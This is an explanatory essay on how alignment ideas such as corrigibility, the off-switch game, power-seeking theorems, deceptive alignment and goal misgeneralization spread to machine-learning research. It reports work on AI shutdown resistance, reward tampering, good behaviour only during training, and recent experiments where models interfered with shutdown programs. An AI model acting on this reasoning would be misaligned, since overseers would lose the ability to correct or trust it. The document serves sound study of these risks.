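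Altair's reply to the critic was more modest than his essay. He said he constantly checks his assumptions against reality and does want a theory that makes testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years of work he did not yet have one, and he said he would not be surprised if it took a few more. His reply answers the complaint that his research is disconnected from reality, but it makes the advisers' deadline more pressing.

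Cole Wyeth, whose work with Hutter on embedding AIXI appeared the same year, offered Altair's critics a prediction about existing systems. He had expected language models to predict data generated by random programs reasonably well, as Solomonoff induction does, without extra training for the task. He reported that they apparently do, though he called the evidence "very loose". Dewey had raised the possibility in 2017 that a network might count as an approximation of Solomonoff induction without that description being useful. Wyeth's result supports the description, but it does not yet help anyone foresee a failure. It also does not test what MIRI added to Solomonoff induction, such as its work on embedded agency.

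Some researchers also accept the problem of time and carry on. *My research agenda in agent foundations* says that one more person would do more good by helping to slow AI development and deployment than by joining agent foundations. Its author continues in the field anyway, because of a greater talent for theory, and hopes that others will handle policy.

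## Three concepts restated as models and experiments

Three ideas from MIRI's circle reached machine-learning researchers as models and experiments. Researchers modeled corrigibility as a small game between a person and a robot, turned instrumental convergence into a theorem about decision processes, and studied inner misalignment in experiments with simple video games. Outsiders could check and extend these versions, but they left out much of what had worried MIRI.

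### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) asks how to build a powerful AI system that has no incentive to resist correction. An agent usually achieves less of its goal if its programmers replace that goal, so it has a reason to stop them, even if it understands that they meant to give it a different one. A corrigible agent should at least tolerate attempts to change it or turn it off, and should not deceive or manipulate its programmers. It should also repair or report broken safety measures and make sure any new agents it builds are corrigible too.

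The authors wanted an agent that would never have a reason to look for ways to mislead people, rather than a resisting agent held back by penalties. An agent that loses points for deception still gains by finding a way to mislead people that the programmers' definition of deception doesn't cover.

They study the question using a shutdown button. The agent acts once, observes whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The task is to combine two utility functions: U<sub>N</sub>, which describes the agent's normal goal and may contain mistakes, and U<sub>S</sub>, which rewards shutting down.

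Simply switching from U<sub>N</sub> to U<sub>S</sub> when someone presses the button does not work. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 4, and the chance of a press is 50%. The agent expects 7. If it can prevent the press by giving up 1, it gets 9, so it prevents the press. If shutdown is worth 16 instead, the agent expects 13 and can get 16 by making sure that someone presses the button. An agent that cannot reach the button might get it pressed by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers.

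### Utility indifference

Utility indifference, a technique that Stuart Armstrong of Oxford developed, removes both incentives by adding a correction to U<sub>S</sub>. After a first action a<sub>1</sub>, the correction is

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a_1].$$

The last term cancels the value the agent expected from shutdown, and the other term replaces it with the value the agent would have expected from carrying on. When shutdown is worth 4, the correction is 6, so both outcomes are worth 10. The agent then gains nothing by causing or preventing a press. It still shuts down after one, because by then the correction is a constant and its choice among the remaining actions depends only on U<sub>S</sub>.

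The agent also becomes indifferent to things that its programmers want it to care about. Soares and colleagues imagine it writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. The agent could make the machinery stop safely when someone presses the button, but it would not use even a moment of computing time to do so, because if the machinery ignores the button, U<sub>S</sub> falls and the correction rises by the same amount.

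The correction has another flaw, which a coin toss can illustrate. Suppose the agent's normal goal gives it 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If the agent just watches, it expects 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so the expected value given no press is 10, and the correction also credits the agent with 10 after a press. The agent builds the arm because it then expects 10 instead of 5. A more capable agent might commit itself to doing damage whenever it did worse than expected, so that people would shut it down.

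*Utility indifference*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, requires that the AI want to keep its switch working even if it can modify itself. The 2015 formula does not meet this requirement. Soares and colleagues concluded that the problem was wide open, and stressed that they used the button as a toy model of correction in general.

Outsiders could follow the paper without learning a new theory of agents. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* calls the paper's notation clunky but notes that its results follow directly from maximising expected utility. Researchers also applied indifference to reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Laurent Orseau and Armstrong used it to build versions of popular algorithms that do not learn to prevent interruptions.

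Q-learning, a standard algorithm, already behaves similarly. It values each action as if it will act optimally from then on, so it ignores the possibility that someone will interrupt it. Soares and colleagues had proved something close to this about their indifferent agent, which chooses its first action as though nobody will press the button. The work on interruptions gave machine-learning researchers usable algorithms, but it did not address agents that build successors or manipulate people.

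### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changed two of MIRI's assumptions. Its robot tries to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what that utility is. The human decides whether to press the switch according to what is good for her, so a press is evidence that the robot's plan is bad. Both changes came naturally to the researchers, who included Stuart Russell and had recently published a general model of robots that learn what people want.

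The robot moves first and has three options. It can carry out an action a immediately, which bypasses the human and is worth U<sub>a</sub> to her. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting immediately has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2. A faultless human would allow the action when it is good and block it when it is bad, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot does better by leaving the switch alone.

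Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational human is never worse for a robot than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks its action could be either good or bad. They compare this with the classic decision-theory result that free information never lowers the expected value of a decision.

Human error weakens the incentive. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, deferring is worth

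$$0.6(1-e)\times 10-0.4e\times 10=6-10e.$$

This falls to 2 when e = 0.4. Above that error rate, the robot would rather act without asking. The paper's example is a self-driving car that is taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch.

In their own model of error, the human makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. The robot's beliefs about U<sub>a</sub> follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and its gain from deferring, compared with its best alternative, is

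$$\Delta=\sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\pi'(U_a)]-|\mu|\Pr(C).$$

Here π(U<sub>a</sub>) is the probability that the human allows the action, and π′ measures how quickly that probability rises with the action's value. C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is very uncertain and the human responds strongly to what is good for her. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if her choices were unrelated to the action's value, as when lightning cuts the power.

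Making the robot as uncertain as possible would leave it of little use. In the paper's calculations, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty made it more willing to defer but less useful, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

### Follow-up work on the game

The game was easy to modify, and other researchers soon modified it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) treats it as a game of incomplete information, in which chance picks the action's value and the robot cannot always rely on the human to be rational. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025), the robot estimates the human's utilities from the preferences she communicates. If her rationality is limited, the robot leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what she wants. The paper therefore warns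 against building AI systems on machine-learning models that do not represent uncertainty.

Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, shows how much depends on the human's answer being reliable. He uses an example of Russell's in which Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. If Rob thinks the booking is worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with all values equally likely, then booking immediately is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, so Rob has only a slight reason to ask. With this second range, he should book without asking if he would mistake a yes for a no, or a no for a yes, more than about 1.2% of the time.

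Neth also questions whether Rob would always value learning. An agent that gives special weight to the worst case may avoid information because the information could be misleading. The theorem also assumes that Rob is certain he will update his beliefs by the rules of probability, but updating this way is computationally intractable in general. Neth adds that an AI system is a physical object whose updating could go wrong, and that a sufficiently advanced one would know this. MIRI had set out to study limited reasoners that are part of the world, and the game had made it possible to ignore them.

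### Fully updated deference

MIRI's researchers had rejected uncertainty as a solution before the game existed. In the 2015 paper, they imagine a system that has to maximise people's internal satisfaction but is unsure what satisfies them. Its programmers expect to correct it by expressing dissatisfaction. The system would want to find out whether opiates or stimulants please people more, but it would still resist being turned off to stop it from drugging people. It is uncertain about what causes satisfaction, but the programmers' mistake was to make satisfaction the goal.

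Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes the general objection that a machine that defers because it is uncertain will stop deferring once it has learned enough. The table continues the example of the action worth +10 or −10, with a human who makes the wrong choice 5% of the time.

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting immediately | Value of deferring to a faultless human | Value of deferring to a human with 5% error |
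|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 5.5 |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 9 |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 9.4 |

In this example, deferring beats acting only if the human is less likely to be wrong than the robot. If the human never makes mistakes, the advantage of deferring shrinks towards zero as the robot becomes certain.

A machine that expects to learn more about its goal may also resist shutdown until it has. In Arbital's example, a machine has narrowed its possible goals down to two, and the people around it know which one is right. Suppose a compromise between the goals would score 40 under either of them, while the people would score 60 under the right one if the machine shut down and left them to act. If those are the only options, the machine should shut down. But if it could avoid shutdown, find out which goal is right and then score 90, it would do that instead. Hadfield-Menell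 and colleagues acknowledged that their model leaves out this possibility. In their game, the robot can learn what the human wants only from her decision about the switch. They noted that if the robot had other sources of information, it might disable the switch, learn more and then decide.

Arbital argues that making the machine believe it will never learn the right goal by watching people would defeat the purpose. If people's behaviour carries no information about the right goal, the machine has no reason to trust their decision to shut it down.

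A defender of the game can reply that a machine which has really learned what people want does no harm by acting on it. The disagreement is therefore about whether the machine would learn the right thing. Arbital argues that with any learning rule people currently know how to write, the machine would probably learn something far from what they value. It would also resist changes to the rule, just as it would resist changes to a fixed goal. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates the problem with an AI that is supposed to optimise human preferences but plans to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, and is unsure which colour that is.

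Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, makes a similar point in terms closer to machine learning. He builds small decision problems in which programmers' errors in the robot's model of possible rewards remove its incentive to obey shutdown commands. He would prefer a guarantee that depends on one small verified module being correct rather than on everything the robot believes about its goals.

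The off-switch game theorem and MIRI's objection are compatible. A machine with an accurate model of its own uncertainty has a reason to defer to reliable people while it is learning from them. MIRI wanted corrigibility as protection in case that model was wrong. The game made the problem easier for outsiders to work on, but it assumed away the hardest part and left out much of the original definition of corrigibility, including manipulation, repairing safety measures and designing successors.

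*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) generalises earlier results on shutdown resistance to partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state of its environment. In the paper's setting, the agent earns no reward after shutdown, a little in catastrophic states, and more than twice the normal maximum for tampering with the reward. An agent that simply maximises expected reward therefore has a strong incentive to tamper and no reason to choose shutdown, even in a catastrophe.

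### A model of resource-seeking

Instrumental convergence began as an informal argument. In 2008 Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with almost any goal would try to preserve themselves, keep their goals and acquire resources. Nick Bostrom later refined the argument and illustrated it with an AI that turns all available matter into paperclips. Some researchers found the argument obvious, while others found it absurd.

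*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) presents a model meant to help the two sides find where they disagree. The model's universe consists of separate regions. The agent's resources determine what it can do in each region, and its actions may use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the values it places on the final state of each region. The agent is indifferent to a region if it values every state of that region equally.

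Suppose people live in a region to which the agent is indifferent. The main theorem shows that the agent won't leave them alone if it can extract resources from the region without using up more than it gains, and if those resources let it do better elsewhere than it could without them. Every optimal strategy then involves taking something from the region. An extension covers an agent that cares about the region but has less at stake there than it could gain elsewhere.

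The paper illustrates this with a "Bit Universe", in which each region is a row of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a bit, which destroys it and releases one unit of energy, or spend one unit to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose it cares about a region of four 0s, is indifferent to another four-bit region, and starts with no energy. If it leaves the other region alone, it has to burn two of its own 0s to turn the remaining two into 1s, for a score of 2. If it burns all four bits in the other region, it can score 4.

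The model also addresses the suggestion that intelligent machines would trade with people instead of robbing them. In the model, an agent trades when it would gain more by trade than by force. Even though space contains far more energy than the Earth, the agent would leave the Earth's resources alone only if it found them not worth collecting in addition to everything else.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares wrote that their theorems would seem trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious. The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions, because extra resources in the model can only widen the agent's choices. The model is more useful for showing which assumptions a sceptic has to reject. A sceptic might say that AI systems will not maximise a utility function over the whole world, and the paper names avoiding such systems as one way to escape the danger.

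The authors also admitted that their agent has unlimited reasoning power and stands outside its environment. MIRI's programme was trying to get away from this type of agent, and the model can represent loss of life or growth in intelligence only awkwardly as a result. They presented the work as a poster at a workshop of the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference, according to MIRI's *New paper* (2015). Richard Ngo, in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, later gave the work as an example of translation that had not been very useful, especially compared with MIRI's other research.

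### The power-seeking theorem

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) moved the question into the standard mathematics of reinforcement learning. It appeared in 2021 at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences. The paper studies Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states and collects a reward in each. A policy specifies what the agent does in every state, and an optimal policy collects as much reward as possible. The paper examines what optimal policies have in common across different reward functions.

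A decision tree shows the main idea. An agent can shut down or enter a room with doors to outcomes A, B and C. All four outcomes, including shutdown, are permanent, and a far-sighted agent goes to whichever has the highest reward. Shutdown comes first in 6 of the 24 possible rankings of the outcomes by reward, so the agent enters the room in the other 18.

The proof relies on symmetry. For any reward function that ranks shutdown highest, swapping the rewards for shutdown and A makes the agent prefer to enter the room. Swapping shutdown with B or C has the same effect, so each reward function that favours shutdown has three counterparts that favour the room. The proof doesn't assume that the agent has an instinct for survival. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for environments in which one option contains a copy of the possibilities available through another.

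They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\big[V_R^*(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

V*<sub>R</sub> is the most reward the agent can collect from state s under reward function R, and γ sets how much it values future rewards. The formula subtracts the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot control, and averages over reward functions. If every reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has power 1/2 and the room has power 3/4, the average of the highest of three such numbers. An agent that enters the room is therefore seeking power in this sense.

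The tendency depends on foresight. An agent that cares only about the next state compares the reward for shutdown with the reward for standing in the room. If the rewards are random and independent, it is equally likely to prefer either.

The theorem gave machine-learning researchers an exact claim about objects they already studied, but it has less bearing on people than the earlier model did. An agent can gain options without taking anything from anyone, and the proof does not show that it would seek power over humans in particular. The figure of 18 out of 24 is also a count of reward functions, which designers do not choose at random. They could deliberately pick one that favours shutdown when someone asks for it.

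Philosophers have since examined what such theorems can predict. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals. But he thinks the claim may be of limited help in predicting behaviour, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give. One option might bring more money and another more allies. Thorstad, in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, traces these theorems from Benson-Tilsen and Soares onwards and questions what they show about the risk of an AI catastrophe.

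Turner came to doubt that his theorem was much use for understanding trained networks. The paper had left the step from optimal policies to learned ones for future work. In a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*, he argued that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that reward need not become a network's goal. A network trained on the decision tree might learn only to repeat the route that earned reward in training. Its behaviour would then depend on how it learned, and researchers could not tell what it had learned by counting the reward functions that favour each route.

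### Inner misalignment and learned optimisers

Inner misalignment is the gap between what training rewards and what a network learns to pursue. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, gave the idea its standard form. The paper, which Scott Garrabrant of MIRI co-wrote, develops the worry about subsystems that also appears in "Embedded Agency".

Training searches for a network with a low loss. That network might itself work by searching, comparing possible plans against an objective of its own. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls such a network a mesa-optimiser. Its behaviour could go wrong in two ways. The loss might fail to capture what the designers want, which is a failure of outer alignment, or the network's own objective might differ from the loss, which is a failure of inner alignment. The paper compares the second failure to evolution,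 which selected humans for leaving descendants, but humans pursue food, sex and status for their own sake and invented contraception.

The most worrying case is called deceptive alignment. A network whose objective differs from the training objective might detect that it is in training and predict that bad behaviour would lead its trainers to change it. It would then have a reason to behave well until training ended. This combines inner misalignment with instrumental convergence, since the network protects its goal so that it can achieve it later.

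Machine-learning researchers had no straightforward way to test this account, because they would have needed to find a search process among the network's parameters, and then an objective within that search. They could more easily test, from behaviour alone, whether a network pursues the wrong goal in a new situation.

### Goal misgeneralization

Langosco, Koch and colleagues did this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). Their best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels. The player starts at the left and must get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In training, the coin was always at the far right. The researchers then tested the trained agent on levels with the coin in a random place.

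The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level instead. In an ordinary failure under unfamiliar conditions, the agent might have lost that competence and fallen into a pit or stopped moving. When the researchers moved the coin in a small percentage of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind collected more examples in *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough For Correct Goals* (2022). One agent learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When the researchers replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following and lost points. The researchers also gave a language model examples in which it had to ask for the values of unknown variables before working out a sum.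 When a new sum had no unknowns, the model still asked an unnecessary question.

These experiments made part of inner misalignment concrete for researchers, who could see the failure on a screen, measure how often it happened and test ways to reduce it. But the CoinRun result does not show that the agent has an internal objective or compares plans. It may have learned little more than to keep moving right. The agent also did not know it was in training, so the experiment could not test deceptive alignment.

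Ngo objects to the term itself in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, because saying that an agent misgeneralized implies that there was a correct way to generalize. He thinks the underlying problem of inner misalignment is that correct generalization is not well defined. In the CoinRun training levels, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" earned the same reward, so the agent's experience gave it no reason to prefer one to the other, although the researchers knew which one they intended.

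The term is easier to defend for CoinRun than for most systems that matter. The game's code gives a reward for the coin wherever it appears, so there is a right answer about what the agent should do on the test levels. If people instead train a system by rating its answers to ordinary questions and then ask it to run a company, no rating covers the new situation, and the raters might disagree about what their ratings imply. Ngo considers this difficulty central, and an experiment with a known right answer avoids it.

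### Language models since 2025

The CoinRun agents learned a single game from scratch, and such experiments are now mostly of historical interest. Large language models are trained on text about people, AI systems, safety tests and off switches before anyone gives them a task, so researchers in 2025 and 2026 could test some of the original concerns more directly.

In shutdown experiments, researchers give a model a task in a simulated computer system and let it discover that a program is about to switch it off. Some models have interfered with the program to finish the task, although the results vary with the model and the wording of its instructions. This fits Russell's remark, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues quote, that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". But a model might also interfere because its training rewarded finishing tasks and overcoming obstacles, without any reasoning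 about its own survival. The behaviour alone doesn't show which explanation is right. The off-switch game doesn't either, because it assumes a robot that maximises expected utility, and Neth grants that nothing in the architecture of current language models obviously corresponds to such a rule.

Other experiments have found that further training a language model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated conversations. This effect, called emergent misalignment, is hard to describe as the pursuit of one wrong goal. Some researchers instead think of a language model as having learned many possible characters, or personas, from which further training selects. In the discussion of *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*, one commenter suggested that this idea had helped guide the research on emergent misalignment. Another thought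 that the work on personas had produced nothing of value and consisted of unfalsifiable stories.

Language models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested. This makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of how a model will behave in use, a difficulty that the theory of deceptive alignment predicted. But a model may recognise a test without having a hidden objective, so researchers now combine behavioural tests with attempts to find out what the model represents internally. The CoinRun experiments had set aside this question about a network's internal workings.

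## How alignment ideas reach machine-learning researchers

People who want machine-learning researchers to use ideas from alignment research disagree about how to get them to do so. One approach is to translate the ideas into the language of deep learning. Eliezer Yudkowsky put more faith in stating problems so simply that students could see nobody had solved them. Richard Ngo led one of the translations, but later decided that alignment researchers should have developed their concepts separately until there were AI systems that machine-learning researchers could not describe without those concepts.

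Most of the ideas in this dispute are about how trained networks could go wrong. Few come from the mathematics of highly reliable agent design, so how well they have spread among machine-learning researchers is only indirect evidence of how that mathematics might spread.

### A translation into deep-learning terms

In August 2022 Ngo posted the first version of a report that aimed to restate earlier arguments about misalignment in terms of deep learning. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann developed it into a research paper, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022). They complained that most earlier writing relied on abstract concepts, particularly from classical AI, and that writers who did discuss deep learning did so very informally and barely engaged with its literature. This left open whether any version of the arguments applied to the way people now train AI systems.

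The argument started from a specific training process. A large network first learns to predict data such as text. Researchers then use people's feedback on its behaviour to learn a reward function, and reinforcement learning adjusts the network to earn more reward. Leading language models of the time were trained in a similar way, so readers could compare each step of the argument with something they knew.

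The argument begins with reward hacking, a term machine-learning researchers already use for earning reward in ways the designers did not want. In one experiment, researchers used human feedback to train a program to grab a ball with a claw. The program learned to place the claw between the ball and the camera, which looked like a grasp to the human judges. Ngo and colleagues then add situational awareness, the ability to use knowledge about oneself and one's circumstances when choosing actions. A network with this ability might know what its supervisors check for, behave well where it expects to be caught and exploit their mistakes elsewhere. Penalising the misbehaviour they catch could then teach it which kinds go unnoticed.

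Ngo and colleagues next consider what it means for a network to have goals. "Risks from Learned Optimization" had defined a mesa-optimiser by its internal search, but they ask whether a network consistently selects its behaviour by predicting whether it will lead to some favoured set of outcomes. Their example is PlaNet, a program that learns one model of how the world changes and another of how much reward each state brings. It generates many sequences of actions, predicts where each would lead and estimates the total reward. If the reward model has learned to represent desirable outcomes, researchers can identify it as the program's goal. They say it is an important open question whether a single network without such separate parts plans in a similar way. They then argue that a system with misaligned goals of this kind would seek resources and avoid shutdown, which is the claim of instrumental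 convergence.

Translating the ideas into machine-learning terms also gave readers something to test. Ngo and colleagues stress that situational awareness refers to behaviour, not to awareness in the philosophical or psychological sense. Other researchers had asked language models about their own architecture and training, with inconclusive results. When Ngo and colleagues put such questions to a version of GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, it answered 85% correctly without being shown examples.

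Some of the argument still lacked formal definitions or clean observations to support it, and the paper defends reasoning about such things. It argues that nobody can formally verify that a large network will behave as intended, that new abilities may appear with little warning, and that progress may be too fast for researchers to wait until a danger is plain.

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2024) published their position paper at ICLR, one of the main machine-learning conferences. In the conference abstract, they describe their subject as the technical difficulty of fine-tuning "hypothetical AGI systems", where AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people on a wide range of cognitive tasks. Later that year, Yin and Berklich (2024) presented the paper in a computer science course at Rose-Hulman, an engineering college in Indiana. The arguments passed peer review and reached a classroom, but this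 doesn't show that machine-learning researchers changed what they worked on. Ngo has since greatly lowered his opinion of the paper's value.

MIRI's mathematics would be harder to treat this way, partly because of how MIRI chose its problems. Soares told Open Philanthropy that MIRI expected to have more impact on questions that did not naturally fit the established methods of computer science. He described its most interesting findings as "low-hanging fruit on strange branches". Researchers who choose a problem because it suits no existing subfield will struggle to restate it in that subfield's terms. For example, Soares admitted that the ideas in the delays paper barely fitted the framework of online learning, and reviewers from that field judged the paper harshly.

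### Posing problems simply

In a 2016 email conversation with Soares, who later published excerpts, Yudkowsky used the example of an AI's off switch to describe how progress happens. In his account, people first joke that they want AIs to have an off switch, but that holding it might be dangerous. Then they realise that making an AI indifferent to its switch is an open problem. Someone later solves the problem for a system with unlimited computing power. Much later, someone finds a solution that works with the machine-learning techniques in use at the time.

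Yudkowsky and Benya Fallenstein had noticed that Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work". Yudkowsky still considered it a lot of progress in AI safety, because anyone who had seen the proposal and its failure would know there was a problem to solve before building the machine. He expected to win over future graduate students with simple ideas like this one. He wrote that the main benefit to the world came from "posing understandable problems crisply enough so that people can see they are open". He took a difficult proof as a sign that MIRI was still confused about the subject.

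The history of corrigibility partly supports his view. The shutdown problem can be stated with only a button, two utility functions and some arithmetic, and outside researchers took it up in the off-switch game and its successors. But the game relies on the robot's uncertainty about its goal, which MIRI had already rejected as a solution. Outside researchers can therefore be drawn to a clearly stated problem and still end up solving a different one.

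Logical uncertainty fits Yudkowsky's account less well. The puzzle about a distant digit of pi is short, but it did not convince the outside reviewers of "Inductive Coherence" that the problem mattered for AI, though they could see that it was open. The off-switch problem is easier to motivate because anyone can imagine wanting to turn a machine off.

Soares recognised this difficulty. He wrote that MIRI used mathematical intuition to decide which gaps in the theory to pursue, and that the reasoning behind such intuitions was very hard to explain. He hoped outsiders would find the intuitions easier to judge as MIRI built a record of solving its problems or failing to. That evidence would come only at the end of the research, but Yudkowsky wanted the statement of the problem to attract people to do the research.

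### Ngo's case for separate development

Ngo set out his change of mind on 24 February 2026 in *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology*. He argues that machine-learning and alignment researchers had such different basic concepts that translating between them was laborious and rarely worth the effort. Machine-learning researchers raised objections that seemed extremely nitpicky to alignment researchers. Ngo blames both the difficulty of communicating and motivated reasoning, and cites as an example an essay by the AI researcher François Chollet arguing that an intelligence explosion is impossible. Even researchers who accepted a concept in principle found it hard to follow through its consequences, partly because these could upset their career plans and their sense of who they were.

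Ngo's simplest example is giving an AI an instruction in ordinary language. Machine-learning researchers used to think of an agent's goal as something the designer sets through a reward function. To them, telling the agent what to do in English was a kind of type error, like giving a program a word where it needs a number. Then language models began to follow instructions, and the idea became normal. Ngo thinks most machine-learning researchers would still give a confused answer if asked why the models follow instructions.

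He says much the same about situational awareness. He thinks the alignment community's concepts won out because they described language models better, and that machine-learning researchers added them to their own without working out how the two sets fitted together. He wishes alignment researchers had paid less attention to machine learning's ontology. He calls the push for engagement by Open Philanthropy and others, including his past self, a significant mistake, and thinks early exposure to machine-learning criticism would have harmed unfinished ideas. He concedes that machine-learning researchers are good at making alignment researchers more precise and more attentive to the existing literature.

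One of the projects Ngo criticises is OpenAI's research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels. The researchers used this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. Ngo thought it unpromising from the start because it stayed within machine learning's ontology. A commenter on *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* recalled that this was deliberate, so that machine-learning researchers could contribute, and agreed that the plan had not worked out. Neither Ngo nor the commenter explains what would have counted as success, so the case is hard to use as evidence.

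Ngo is less sure about out-of-context reasoning, a term he associates with the researcher Owain Evans. It means a model's use of information from its training that is not in the prompt. Ngo and his co-authors cite experiments on this as evidence about situational awareness. In them, language models changed their answers to match AI systems described in their training data, even when the descriptions contained no sample answers. Ngo thinks that putting the idea in machine-learning terms has helped Evans and others do interesting experiments. This counts against his general advice, especially since the translation helped researchers study situational awareness, one of the concepts that he says succeeded by describing language models well.

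### Arguments and evidence from language models

Situational awareness became a usable concept partly because language models improved and partly because someone had first turned it into questions with right and wrong answers. Tests were inconclusive on earlier models, but GPT-4 did well on them. Without those questions, GPT-4 could have had the same abilities, and researchers would have had no particular reason to connect them with a risk.

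An explanation from an alignment researcher may also have influenced Ilya Sutskever, a leading machine-learning researcher and co-founder of OpenAI. Ngo's impression is that Sutskever began to take situational awareness seriously after Ajeya Cotra, who had used the term in her writing on AI risk, gave a talk about it at OpenAI. He thinks this was one of the main reasons Sutskever moved into alignment research. This is a second-hand report about one person, so it can't show how a field changes, but it suggests that explanation and better models worked together.

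Both communities had to adjust to models that follow instructions, so instructions don't divide them as neatly as Ngo suggests. MIRI's formal work also wrote goals as functions, such as AIXI's sum of rewards and the two utility functions in the shutdown problem. An English instruction is no easier to express in those models than in classical reinforcement learning. Ngo notes that training models to follow instructions helped bridge the gap partly by introducing the persona, a concept that belonged to neither community's ontology.

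Language models have also made some alignment concepts easier to observe than others. Researchers can watch a model follow an instruction or recognise that it is being tested, but they cannot watch it run into the Löbian obstacle. When a model makes an arithmetic mistake, they have little reason to use a theory of logical uncertainty. Ngo nevertheless says that MIRI's former agent foundations team did a lot of great thinking and still does. He advises such researchers to build a different ontology until it can replace the dominant one.

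Some comments on his essay point to possible drawbacks of this advice. One person trying to follow it could not tell whether they were succeeding, did not expect anyone else to be able to tell either, and found this stressful. Another was applying ideas from cognitive science about the role of the body and environment in thought. Readers with the technical skill to develop these ideas found them foreign, while readers who understood them lacked the technical training. This person's projects stopped because there was no realistic way to reach an audience. Developing an idea separately protects it from unhelpful criticism, but it can leave the author with nobody to correct or continue the work.

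The commenter also objected to Ngo's claim that alignment researchers now rely on vague terms of their own, such as scheming, in which an AI system secretly works against its overseers. The commenter replied that researchers do not treat scheming as all-or-nothing, and that it would be unrealistic to delay experiments until researchers understand honesty scientifically. The commenter saw recent work on personas at the AI company Anthropic as largely an attempt to make the idea understandable to laboratories that are less convinced of it. If so, Anthropic is doing the kind of translation that Ngo advises against, with a concept he credits to outsiders.

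### Which terms researchers know

In February and March 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, Vael Gates, a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about alignment for a project called *Interviews*. Gates had selected 92 of them at random from submissions to two leading machine-learning conferences. Of those interviewed, 76% had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment.

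*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at the NeurIPS conference, and about 10% responded. The respondents rated their knowledge of eight terms on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". The four alignment terms included scalable oversight (supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people) and coherent extrapolated volition (Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed). The machine-learning terms included empirical risk minimization (choosing the predictor with the lowest error on the training examples) and Markov random fields (a family of probability models).

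| Term | All respondents who knew at least a little about it | Academics who knew at least a little about it |
|---|---|---|
| Machine learning algorithms | 100% | 100% |
| Logistic regression | 98% | 100% |
| AI alignment problem | 67% | 70% |
| Markov random fields | 59% | 56% |
| Empirical risk minimization | 57% | 74% |
| Scalable oversight | 42% | 37% |
| Instrumental convergence | 37% | 30% |
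| Coherent extrapolated volition | 23% | 20% |

Only 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well. (Field's abstract gives this as the share who had "heard of" the term, but the detailed results show that 21% had good knowledge of it.) Many experts also lack the specialist vocabulary of their own field. Over 40% of respondents had at most heard of empirical risk minimization, a basic idea in learning theory.

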